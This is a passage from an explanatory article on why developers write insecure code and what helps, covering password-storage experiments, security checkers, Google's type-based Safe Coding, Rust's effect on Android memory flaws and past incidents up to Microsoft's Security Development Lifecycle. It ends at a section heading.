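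The difference between 4 and 13 freelancers is large. The researchers estimate that the instruction multiplied the odds of a secure submission by about 6.5, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 37. They found no significant effect of higher pay, years of Java experience or having stored passwords before, but a sample this small would reveal only big effects.

Ten of the freelancers thought a client who wants security should ask for it. One who had stored passwords in plain text asked where the requirements mentioned encryption and said he might have missed it. When the researchers asked the 18 freelancers who had stored passwords this way to fix it, 12 added a hash. Half of those who complied in some form took about three hours or less. One called the job "a piece of cake" and added an unsalted MD5 hash in ten minutes. Another wanted €20 extra.

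About one in five of the freelancers who weren't told about security coded securely anyway, which is about as close as an experiment gets to measuring a norm. A one-sentence instruction raised the share to about three in five, which is a large effect given that no course was involved.

But the last row of the table is a good argument for education. Even with the instruction, fewer than a third of the freelancers produced storage that a specialist would accept. Eight of the 43 used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them believed the result was very tough to decrypt. Others used MD5 because they had always used it. A reminder can only help people use what they already know or can quickly find, and some of what these freelancers knew was out of date.

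The study also provides direct evidence that developers, in self-reports such as the surveys, overstate how securely they code. Thirty freelancers said afterwards that they store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code.

*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that, in a later online study, developers employed at various companies chose more secure methods than students or freelancers had. Asking them for security still made a difference. They knew they were taking part in research, but this may not matter much, because the team also repeated the freelancer study without the fake company and found no significant difference. People who volunteer for such a study may also be more careful than their colleagues.

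Other researchers have found a similar mismatch between what programmers know about security and the code they write. Acar and colleagues gave three security tasks to 307 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 162 of them stored credentials securely. More experienced programmers did better, but a background in security made no measurable difference. Bau and colleagues hired nine freelancers to build a photo-sharing site and found a wide gap between what they knew about password storage and what they built.

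### Where programmers look for answers

Programmers usually look up how to do unfamiliar tasks, so the quality of what they find may matter more than what they learned in class. In a 2016 laboratory study, Acar and colleagues gave developers an unfinished Android app and four tasks, including storing data and setting up an encrypted connection, and assigned them different sources of information. According to the summary in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), developers who used Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site, wrote the code that worked most often but was the least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked.

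Under a deadline, most people would choose the first group's results, because an employer can see at once whether an app works but may never find out whether it is secure. Stack Overflow's users also reward answers that solve the immediate problem. Two earlier studies had found answers there that removed an error message about an encrypted connection by turning off the protection that triggered it.

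The 2017 study also found security-related code copied from Stack Overflow in 15.4 percent of 1.3 million Android apps. Of those apps, 97.9 percent, or 196,403, contained at least one insecure piece. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) points out that this count misses some insecure code, because the 2017 researchers labeled code as insecure only when they could demonstrate the problem. The paper adds that the count may also include apps that use an insecure piece in a way that does no harm.

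Programmers need not stop copying code, since every student in the Bonn experiments who stored passwords securely had copied the code for doing so. Among the freelancers, the researchers traced 16 solutions to the internet. Seven of those used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are both suitably slow methods, and nine used something outdated or wrong. If the first answer people find is good, copying spreads good practice to people who never studied it. Correcting a popular answer might improve more code than teaching another class, though none of these studies tested this.

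Advice can also reach a programmer while the insecure code is on the screen. Gorski and colleagues built such advice into a programming library and tested it online with 53 GitHub users. Of the participants who received a warning with advice, 73 percent improved their insecure code. This is still education in the sense that programmers get an explanation of what is wrong and what to do instead, but they don't have to remember it for years.

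### Whether company courses work

These experiments tested reminders, sources and warnings rather than courses, so they don't show how much an employer gains by sending its developers to a training day. A company can compare the number of flaws in its software before and after training, but it rarely changes only one thing. Microsoft's mandatory yearly training, for instance, was part of a much larger security program, so a fall in the number of flaws can't be attributed to the training.

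A trial that assigns developers to a course at random would settle the matter, and it needn't be enormous. Suppose a company hopes that a course will double the share of developers who store passwords securely without being told, from the freelancers' 19 percent to 38 percent. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²
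```

Here p1 and p2 are the two shares, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. Each group would need about 85 people, four times as many as in the freelancer study. At €200 per person, the fees would total €34,000, which is a lot for a university department but very little for a large software company.

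Even a good course can't remove every obstacle. Gasiba and colleagues let developers explain in their own words why they didn't use secure coding guidelines. Twelve answered that security wasn't a requirement and nine that their company focused on products, while only four mentioned limited knowledge. These are small numbers, and people may prefer to blame the company, but the rest of the survey is consistent with these answers. Developers mostly rejected the idea that they may ignore the guidelines to deliver faster. Among the statements about their ability to comply, they agreed least with the one saying they had enough time. They also tended to disagree that anyone checked compliance. Developers in this position already have roughly the right attitude, and a course would tell them to do something their managers have left them no time to do.

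### The people who build the tools

The best reply to all this is that education was always going to work through a small number of trained specialists, who build the libraries, run the reviews and find the attacks before criminals do, rather than by improving every programmer. Most people benefit from secure software without knowing how it works. On this view, the average programmer's ignorance matters much less than whether there are enough specialists.

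The NSF panelists gave several examples. Jaeger said that in 2002 an attacker could often take over a whole computer through a single vulnerability. Researchers then worked on limiting each program to the access it needs and on finding flaws automatically. Much of this work ended up in commercial products. Android, for example, relies on several versions of a control that engineers first developed for military systems. Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington said that he and Kevin Fu began studying an implanted heart defibrillator in 2006. They found that an unauthorized person could change its settings by radio and make it deliver a large shock. Kohno believes such research has made millions of cars and countless medical devices more secure.

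The panelists were celebrating the program that had paid for their work, and none of them tried to estimate what industry would have built without them. The program also grew from about 37 projects and just under $5 million at the start to more than 1,000 active awards worth almost $400 million, according to Landwehr and colleagues. It would be useful to weigh the benefits against that cost. Still, it's hard to see who else would have built these defenses if universities had trained nobody in security.

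The password experiments offer more controlled evidence. Someone who understood salts and slow hashes wrote Spring's password function. Among students who achieved any security, all but one of those using Spring scored 6 out of 7, while those who had to secure the passwords themselves scored from 2 to 6. Students who might have struggled to explain the purpose of a salt thus benefited from a specialist's knowledge.

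Spring's built-in function for storing passwords securely helped only the students who went looking for it. Students who used Spring but weren't told to store passwords securely had the same function available, and none of them did. In a 2007 programming contest, teams of professionals also almost never used the password storage that came with many of their frameworks. Specialists can make the safe method easy, but as long as it is optional, programmers still have to think of using it.

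Code reviewers can catch what the programmer forgot if they notice it. In the industry survey, 71 percent of the developers whose companies checked compliance with the guidelines said that colleagues did so in code review. Only about half of all the developers surveyed thought they could recognize a given weakness. The Bonn group also asked 44 freelancers to review a piece of insecure password code. The results resembled those of the programming studies, and it again mattered whether the researchers had mentioned security.

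If a framework stored passwords securely by default, every programmer who used it would benefit from the specialists' work. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for such a framework for their first study but couldn't find one.

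## Tools, safe defaults and safer languages

The Bonn researchers were looking for a framework that stored passwords securely by default. Most security tools leave far more to the programmer. A checker prints a warning, which somebody has to read, believe and act on. A library offers a safe function but usually leaves the unsafe one available. A few frameworks remove the unsafe option, and some programming languages reject programs that contain certain flaws. Results improve when programmers have less to remember, though the best figures come from Google, which measured its own work.

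### Checkers that warn

In 1991 a programmer working on X, a widely used system for displaying windows on a screen, wrote a line that read a font file without limiting the length of the text. This created a buffer overflow that could give an ordinary user complete control of some machines. Developers found it in 2014 with cppcheck, a free static analysis tool. Cppcheck had existed since 2009, and other tools could have found the flaw even earlier if someone had run them, according to Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues in *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools* (2015).

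Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 people to find out why developers neglect these tools (*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, 2013). Sixteen were professional developers at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers asked participants about their past experience, watched them use a checker and invited them to design a better one. Participants who couldn't show their employer's code ran FindBugs, a free checker for Java, on an open-source project.

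All 20 participants thought static analysis was worth using, but 19 had trouble understanding the results. Seventeen complained that the tools were hard to adjust, and 15 that they fitted badly into the working day. Fourteen complained about the output, which often contained many warnings, some of them about code that was fine. One participant described a long list from FindBugs as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Another was reluctant to switch off a category of warnings because he might forget to switch it back on. Most wanted the tool to suggest fixes as well as report problems. All the participants had used such tools, so the interviews explain why people give up on them but not why others never try them.

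False alarms are hard to avoid when most code is safe. Suppose a program makes 10,000 database calls, of which 100 are unsafe, and a checker catches 90 percent of the unsafe calls and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It prints 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so about 15 percent of its warnings are correct. If the programmers improve until only ten calls are unsafe, the same checker prints 9 correct warnings and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent are correct. Better programmers so have more reason to ignore the checker. The toolmaker can make it less sensitive, but it will usually miss more real flaws.

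A correct warning may not be enough either. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* describes a study in which researchers gave ten developers a security checker and a program full of flaws. The tool offered several repairs but too little information about their advantages and drawbacks, so the developers struggled to choose. The warnings that Gorski and colleagues tested worked better, perhaps because they concerned a single library and came with specific advice.

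Some tools avoid most false alarms by running the program. Fuzzing, for example, means feeding it large numbers of unexpected inputs and watching for crashes. Google (2024) says OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has helped to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects that developers then fixed. But Google now concentrates on preventing flaws, partly because of what it has learned about the limits of detection. Christoph Kern of Google explains those limits in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024). A large program can be in so many states that testing and analysis find only a fraction of its flaws. Many of these methods are also too slow to run before a programmer's change joins the shared code, so they can't reduce the rate at which new flaws get in.

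### Who uses a checker

Witschey and colleagues studied what distinguishes developers who use security tools from those who don't. They wrote a survey based on their earlier interviews with 42 professional developers, and managers and other contacts at 14 companies helped distribute it in the first round. Of the 194 people who answered the question about their own habits, 130 never or almost never used security tools, 48 used them occasionally and 16 usually did. These people weren't a random sample, and most of the responses came from a small number of companies, but it is still striking that two-thirds made little or no use of tools that were often free.

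To get more users for comparison, the researchers sent a shorter version to five mailing lists for users of security tools. They kept 61 responses after discarding 313 that had taken less than five minutes. Many of the discarded responses apparently came from automated programs, perhaps because of the $15 gift cards.

Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. For each statement, the researchers estimated how much one extra point of agreement multiplied the odds that a developer used security tools at least occasionally.

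| Statement, in shortened form | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 |
| People who use them have more prestige here | 3.16 |
| My organization often holds training on them | 2.65 |
| I learned about them at university | 2.08 |
| I would be embarrassed if my software were insecure | 1.68 |
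| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 |

For a developer with a 25 percent chance of using a tool, one extra point of agreement with the statement about seeing others use such tools raises the chance to about 60 percent, while one extra point on the importance of security raises it only to 33 percent. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, summed up the strongest associations as "peer influence and corporate culture" in NC State's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers*.

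This fits the diffusion curve's assumption that people learn from each other. It also suggests one reason security tools spread slowly. When a checker prevents an attack, nothing happens, so colleagues notice nothing unless they see the tool in use.

But combining the two rounds may have inflated the peer effect. The mailing lists supplied 59 of the 123 tool users and only 2 of the 132 non-users. Someone who subscribes to a mailing list about a tool has very probably seen what others do with it. So the comparison is partly between mailing-list members and ordinary employees, who may differ in many other ways. Causation can also run the other way, since developers who start using a tool tend to meet others who use it. Witschey and colleagues acknowledge that the two samples may differ and that a survey can't establish causes.

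When they put all the statements into a single statistical model, seeing others use the tools remained the strongest predictor, at 3.69. Superiors' expectations dropped out, but working where tools analyze the code automatically during building or testing stayed in, at 2.67. That result is partly circular, because the survey counted automatic analysis as use. It still suggests that an employer can increase use without changing anyone's attitude, by running the tools on every code change. Mandatory programs such as Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle make security tools part of the routine in this way. In the group's earlier interviews, everyone whose employer required the tools used them.

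Later interviews also suggest that colleagues play a role. For *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 practitioners and identified 33 things that drive developers to adopt security practices. One was having people nearby who already follow them, which reminds developers why the extra effort is worthwhile. Such interviews can't show how much each influence matters, but they don't share the survey's problem with mailing lists.

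### Making the unsafe query impossible

An employer who makes a checker compulsory still depends on programmers to deal with its warnings. A safe library function likewise depends on programmers to choose it if the unsafe one is still available. Most database libraries provide parameterized queries, for example, but the function that runs a query accepts any text, including a query that a programmer has built by joining strings. Patchstack traced SQL injection in WordPress plugins partly to raw queries of this sort.

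Kern blames the design of that function. He thinks that if a system requires thousands of programmers to follow an obscure rule every time, it will produce flaws however well they understand it. Google's approach, called Safe Coding, is to change the function so that a query built from a user's text can't reach the database.

The method relies on types. A type is a label that says what sort of value something is, such as a number or a piece of text, and many languages check these labels before a program runs. Google's engineers created a type called `TrustedSqlString` for text that is safe to run as a query, and changed the functions for querying Spanner, one of Google's databases, to accept nothing else. In simplified form, this line now fails before the program ever starts:

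```
db.run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The joined text has the ordinary type `String`, and `db.run` requires a `TrustedSqlString`. The programmer has to create one, using a function that accepts only text written in the program itself:

```
query = trusted("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?")
db.run(query, name)
```

Putting the joined string inside `trusted(...)` fails too, because `trusted(...)` accepts only text written in the program, and a visitor types the name while the program is running. Google enforces this with a small automatic check. Programmers can combine several trusted pieces into longer queries, and text from trusted configuration files also qualifies, but the query-building tools have no function that adds arbitrary text. The easiest way to get the program running is to write a parameterized query, even for a programmer who has never heard of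 SQL injection.

This type check avoids the false alarms of an ordinary checker. To decide whether a joined string is dangerous, an ordinary checker must trace each part to its source, perhaps through dozens of functions and a database. The type check only compares two labels. It does reject some harmless programs, such as one that joins a string the programmer knows to be safe, but the error message is easy to understand and the fix is nearly always the same.

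Google treats web pages the same way. A type called `SafeHtml` marks text that a page can include without risk of XSS. Templates produce it by encoding visitors' input to suit where it appears on the page, so programmers no longer have to choose the encoding themselves. Google has also proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, that lets browsers enforce similar rules on scripts running inside a page.

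According to Kern, around 2014 Google found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2024 it found a low single-digit number a year across all the applications built on the new frameworks. Google Photos had never had a reported XSS flaw in its web interface, and SQL injection was "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. Some of the remaining XSS risk came from old components that Google had exempted from the rules. A small team of security engineers maintains the web libraries and the checks that many thousands of developers use.

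These are Google's own figures, and Kern gives only rough magnitudes, without yearly counts or the number of applications. Google may also have improved in other ways over the ten years. But a fall from tens per application to a handful across all of them is much larger than anything in the studies of training or checkers, and the mechanism explains it well. The programmer in the earlier example, who wrote 99 queries out of 100 safely, had an 87 percent chance of leaving a flaw in at least one of 200 queries. If the framework guarantees that 198 of those queries are safe and the programmer must write the other two by hand under an exemption, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

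Unlike most organizations, Google also controls both the database functions and nearly all the code that calls them, so it could change the functions and repair whatever broke. If WordPress made the same change, many plugins would probably stop working, and nobody could order the volunteers and small firms who write them to fix them. Such a project can offer the safe function, recommend it and warn about the old one, but it is then relying on programmers' habits again.

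### Languages that reject memory errors

Memory errors show even more clearly why careful programmers make mistakes. Kern describes a developer who notices that a large C++ program never releases some of its memory, and adds a line to release it. Code in another part of the program, which the developer may never have seen, still uses that memory. The standard advice for C is not to access memory after releasing it. The developer may know this rule and still break it, because following it would have required knowing the whole program.

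Java and Go solve the problem by releasing memory automatically once nothing refers to it, at some cost while the program runs. Rust solves it earlier, when the compiler translates the source code into a program. Each piece of data has an owner, and the compiler tracks what happens to it:

```
let name = String::from("alice");
drop(name);
println!("{}", name);
```

The second line releases the memory that holds the name, and the third tries to print it. A similar program in C would compile and might print nonsense, crash or create a flaw an attacker could exploit. But the Rust compiler reports an error at the third line and produces no program. For buffer overflows, when the Rust compiler can't tell in advance whether a position lies within a block of memory, the program checks as it runs and stops before it reads or writes outside the block.

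Operating systems sometimes need operations that the compiler can't verify, such as communicating with hardware. Rust lets programmers put these in blocks marked `unsafe`, which reviewers can then examine with particular care. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019, at first mainly Java and Kotlin and later Rust as well. The figures below are for Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors. They combine data from Vander Stoep, Google (2022) and Google's (2024) post on Android's memory safety.

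| Year | Share of all Android vulnerabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 | above 70% | – |
| 2021 | above 70% | – |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2023 | between 24% and 36% | slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | about 36 |
| 2025 | below 20% | – |

The shares for 2020 and 2021 come from a written description of a chart and are less certain than the rest. The number for 2024 is a full-year estimate extrapolated from the 27 flaws reported by September. Google published the 2025 figure in November and expected it to change little.

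The number of memory errors in Android fell by more than four-fifths in five years. The shares and numbers of memory errors imply that other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022, then fell to about 115 in 2024. Some of the increase may be due to where researchers were looking, as with WordPress plugins. Android still became safer, because memory errors are unusually dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36 percent of the vulnerabilities but 86 percent of those with the highest severity rating and 89 percent of those that an attacker could exploit remotely.

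Besides adopting the new languages, Google introduced a more robust memory allocator and expanded its fuzzing, and it notes that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. It gives the languages much of the credit because other projects adopted similar protections without seeing the same shift. That argument is reasonable, though the comparison is informal. More fuzzing would also tend to raise the number of reported flaws for a while, which makes the fall more impressive.

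Vander Stoep also claims that Rust code has over 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than Android's C and C++. Google had found one potential vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust case was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF code marked `unsafe`. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit.

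A rate based on one event is uncertain. The usual 95 percent range for a single observed event is 0.03 to 5.6 expected events, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even at the upper end, the rate for C and C++ would be about 900 times higher, so chance variation in the count wouldn't change the conclusion much.

A bigger weakness is that the comparison may be unfair to C and C++. Google's 2022 post gave the rate of about one flaw per thousand lines for "many" C and C++ components, such as those that handle media and Bluetooth, which may have more flaws than average. Researchers have also had longer to find flaws in the old code. If one counts only the roughly 200,000 lines of Rust in `unsafe` blocks, the same single flaw gives a rate of 5 per million lines, which is 200 times lower than for C and C++. The exact ratio is doubtful, but there is no sign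 in these figures that Rust's rate is close to that of C and C++.

Rust also seems to save time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes and need about 20 percent fewer revisions. Developers later have to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Google compared changes by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, but it didn't assign the languages at random. Some of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, since a team may choose Rust for a new, self-contained component and C++ for a change deep inside an old one, where mistakes are easier to make.

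If even half of the reported gain in speed from using Rust is real, it matters for adoption. Developers in the Linux Foundation's survey named lack of time more often than any other obstacle. A manager who doubts that security is worth a delay can still choose Rust because the work goes faster.

### Why changing only the new code works

Over 70 percent of the Android platform's code is still written in unsafe languages such as C and C++, according to the Android Open Source Project. Yet memory errors fell sharply without Google rewriting the old code.

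Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Programmers find and repair flaws as people use, test and attack a program, so code that has survived for years has fewer left. If old flaws disappear at a steady proportional rate, they have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the share left after t years is:

```
share left = 2^(−t/h)
```

Here h is the half-life, the time in which half the flaws disappear. If h is 2.5 years, a quarter of the flaws remain after five years.

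The evidence for this pattern comes from Google's own projects and from Alexopoulos and colleagues' study of vulnerabilities in open-source software, which Google cites. The study found most of these vulnerabilities in new or recently modified code. Google uses average lifetimes rather than half-lives. Under this kind of decay, the average lifetime is longer than the half-life because a few flaws survive for a very long time. Multiplying the average lifetime by ln(2), about 0.69, gives the half-life.

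| Basis | Average lifetime | Half-life | Share left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android and Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 14% |
| Round figure used above | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 25% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 29% |

Google states that five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code in Android, and 3.4 times fewer in the open-source study. The shares for Android and the study follow from these figures.

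An example shows how much this favors focusing on new code. Suppose a company has added the same amount of C++ every year for twenty years, and the code's memory flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years. Code more than five years old makes up three-quarters of the program but contains only about a quarter of the remaining flaws. Rewriting all of that older code would be enormously expensive and would leave about three-quarters of the flaws in place. If the company instead leaves the old code alone and writes all new code in a memory-safe language, three-quarters of the memory flaws will be gone in five years, provided that people keep looking for them.

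Large projects can't switch to safe languages all at once, so Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to move its new code to them. It assumed that flaws last 2.5 years on average. In the simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities fell substantially even though the total amount of unsafe code was still growing.

Android's record broadly fits this explanation, but its memory errors fell faster than decay alone would predict. If Google had stopped writing unsafe code in 2019, a lifetime of 2.5 years would have reduced 223 flaws to about 30 by 2024. The number fell to about 36 even though Google kept adding C++ throughout. The fall from more than 85 in 2023 to about 36 in 2024 is also too steep for any of the half-lives in the table. Google suggests that its efforts to make the remaining unsafe code safer may have helped, and says that reports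 were unusually high in 2023. The language change probably explains much of the decline, but not all of it.

The half-life also depends on how hard people search. Researchers can calculate a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it, so the data omit undiscovered flaws, and the true decay may be slower. The overflow in X lasted 23 years. With a half-life of 2.5 years, only about one flaw in 600 would survive that long. Some flaws in a huge body of software will, but code that few people examine probably has a much longer half-life than Android's. New search methods, such as the AI-assisted ones behind much of 2026's increase in reported flaws, can also find old flaws that years of use had not revealed.

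### Flaws that no compiler can recognize

An online shop can use a parameterized query, encode every character on the page and run on software written entirely in Rust, yet still let a customer see somebody else's invoice by changing 1042 to 1043 in the web address. The shop is missing an authorization check, so it shows an invoice to anybody who asks for it by number. MITRE ranked this kind of mistake fourth on its 2025 list. A compiler can check that the invoice number is a number, but it can't determine which customers should see which invoices, because that depends on what the shop's owner wants.

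Frameworks can help a little. Kern points out that many applications share the same basic design and therefore the same risks, so one framework can handle part of the problem for all of them. It could, for example, refuse to display a page until the programmer has stated who may see it. That would catch a programmer who forgot about authorization, but not one who wrote "any customer" where the owner wanted "the customer who placed the order". Kern also says that mistakes in the overall design are hard to repair later because so much other code comes to depend on them.

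Command injection doesn't belong in this group, even though it ranks first among the flaws that attackers are known to have used. A type for trusted commands could prevent much of it, just as `TrustedSqlString` prevents SQL injection. It therefore persists more because few systems use this approach than because of any technical barrier.

Another limit is the money and time that adopting a safer language takes, even without a large rewrite. Google has had to build tools that let Rust and C++ work together, develop training and give the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve the connection between the two languages. Rust reviews became faster between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had gained experience, which would mean that inexperience had slowed the earlier reviews. A smaller company can use much of this work for free, but its programmers still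 have to learn the language.

The new-code strategy also does little for software that hardly changes. A firm that maintains an old C program and adds a few hundred lines a year has almost no new code to write in Rust. The program's flaws will become rarer only if someone keeps finding and fixing them, or if the firm pays for a full rewrite. CISA's advice to begin with new code therefore suits Android much better than this firm.

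Developers and their managers must also choose the safer language, and security is only one of their considerations. Meyerovich and Rabkin, whose survey Witschey and colleagues cite, found that social factors and the availability of free libraries influence which languages developers adopt. Developers are therefore less likely to choose a safe language with few libraries, and people have little reason to write libraries for a language that few others use. Google could solve this problem in Android by paying its own engineers to write the missing libraries. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's C code would have to do that work in their spare time.

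## Major incidents and the company mandates that followed

Moving to a safer language or framework takes time and money before it brings any benefit, so someone with authority has to decide to pay for it. Of six well-known incidents between 1988 and 2021, only the worms of 2001 led a large company, Microsoft, to change how nearly all its programmers worked, though people in security often expect a bad enough attack to force such a decision. All six incidents led to changes, but most of the changes helped people install patches or handle emergencies faster. Microsoft took three years to make the new practices compulsory, and in 2024 a government board concluded that the company had drifted away from the priorities behind them.

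### Six incidents and what changed

| Incident | Main change | For whom | How soon | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | A center for reporting flaws and coordinating responses | Internet users generally | Weeks | Yes |
| Code Red and Nimda (2001) | Mandatory security steps in development | Microsoft's programmers | Six months to the first halt, three years to the mandate | Yes, though its priority slipped |
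| Heartbleed (2014) | Money and testing for open-source software | Maintainers of important libraries | Weeks for the money, two years for the testing | Yes, partly under a new organization |
| Equifax (2017) | Faster patching and better records of installed software | Mainly Equifax | Months | At Equifax, with a legal settlement behind it |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Protection for the systems that build software | SolarWinds and suppliers to the US government | Five months to the federal order | Partly |
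| Log4Shell (2021) | Emergency patching and a safer default in one library | Users of Log4j | Days | The default did, but old copies remained |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm in November 1988. It copied itself from machine to machine, slowing thousands of them to a crawl. It spread partly through a buffer overflow in a program that read its input with `gets`, a C function that can't limit how much text it accepts. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency had funded the CERT Coordination Center, which gave people a place to report flaws and later published the early warning about XSS. Programming habits changed much more slowly. The C standards committee didn't remove `gets` from the language until 2011, twenty-three years after the worm, although replacing it usually takes one line.

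Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. One computer could send another a short message and overstate its length. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length and sent back whatever lay next to the message in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation had persuaded about a dozen companies to pledge money for OpenSSL and similar projects, and its Open Source Security Foundation later took over that work. Google started OSS-Fuzz, a testing service, in 2016 partly in response to Heartbleed. These changes gave OpenSSL's volunteers more time and better testing, but they continued to write the library in C.

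Equifax, a US credit bureau, lost the personal data of about 147 million people because it hadn't installed a patch for Apache Struts, a free Java framework. Without the patch, Struts could run part of a visitor's request as a command, a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. The Struts maintainers had published the patch in March 2017, about two months before the thieves got in. Better habits among Equifax's own programmers would have done little to prevent the theft. The obvious lesson for other companies was to know which components they use and update them quickly.

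In the SolarWinds attack, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence inserted their own code into Orion, a network-management program, while SolarWinds was building it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update. The attack didn't depend on a coding mistake in the product. SolarWinds redesigned its build process, and a presidential order in May 2021 led to federal rules on how suppliers develop software. The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate major incidents.

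Log4Shell was another flaw in which a program treated text as instructions. Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events, such as failed logins. If the recorded text contained a certain pattern, Log4j would fetch code from an address in the text and run it, so an attacker could sometimes take over a server by typing into a chat box. The maintainers turned the feature off by default within days. New projects that use a current version get that protection automatically, but owners of existing systems had to find every copy of the library, often buried inside other products. In its first report, in 2022, the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

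Apart from Microsoft's programs, the changed Log4j default is the clearest change to code in this group, but it affected only one library. OSS-Fuzz also acts on code, though it finds flaws after somebody has written them. Emergency work is easier to order, because a manager can tell staff to install a particular update by Friday and check on Monday that they did. No comparable order makes thousands of people write better code, and news coverage has ended by the time they might have learned to.

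### From two worms to a halt in development

In July 2001, the Code Red worm exploited a buffer overflow in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software, and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Microsoft had released a patch for Code Red's flaw a month before the worm appeared. Still, Michael Howard, then a security specialist at the company, recalls that the worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. Microsoft published his account for the twentieth anniversary of its security program.

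A few people at Microsoft had already been trying to improve Windows. Steve Lipner, who managed them, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that a team of two or three was supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the flaws for others to fix. He calls this "a completely naive approach". Development teams kept asking Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc the same questions, so the two wrote a book, *Writing Secure Code*, to answer the basic ones.

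In October 2001 the team building .NET, Microsoft's new application framework, asked Howard to look at some security bugs. The findings led the team to stop development, train everybody and search for more bugs. In December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and gave him a copy of the book. Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Gates, was working on a plan to make security a company-wide priority.

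In a memo to all employees on January 15, 2002, Gates declared "Trustworthy Computing" Microsoft's highest priority and told them to choose security when it conflicted with a new feature. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the memo with some scorn. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, and the article pointed out that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. In Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), Shostack and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier proposed judging the company by its results.

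The first result was mass training in the last week of January. About four trainers taught secure coding to all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in a room that held around 950, according to an interview with DevX. On February 1, all the contributors stopped their normal work and turned to security. The outside analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) also reported the freeze at the time. Lipner says nobody senior had exactly said yes to the idea, though nobody had said no. He remembers the period as chaotic, with the security team barely one step ahead of the developers.

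Microsoft had planned the review to last a month, but it took nearly two. Gates estimated that the security effort had cost more than $100 million in six months, mostly because of the halt (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). That is about $12,000 for each of the 8,500 engineers and roughly 7 percent of the profit the company had just reported for one quarter. Microsoft later gave higher figures. One account mentions more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks (Microsoft, 2003), and another mentions more than 13,000 trained employees and over $200 million. These later totals may cover more staff and a longer period.

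During this period, the teams found half of their Windows bugs through threat modeling, in which engineers try to think like an attacker before they look at individual lines of code. Teams also changed what customers got by default. In Windows Server 2003, the next version for servers, they switched off more than twenty services or gave them fewer privileges. Earlier versions had often run IIS on machines whose owners didn't know it was there. The new version left it off until somebody installed it. That default would have protected many of Code Red's victims even if the code had still contained the overflow.

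Microsoft could hardly stop work on Windows for two months every year, so it needed an approach it could repeat. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, embarrassed the company again in 2003. In 2004 Lipner's group proposed making security work a permanent part of development. Lipner recalls that the meeting with senior management finished early because Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, announced that "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) took effect on July 1, 2004.

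### What the mandate required

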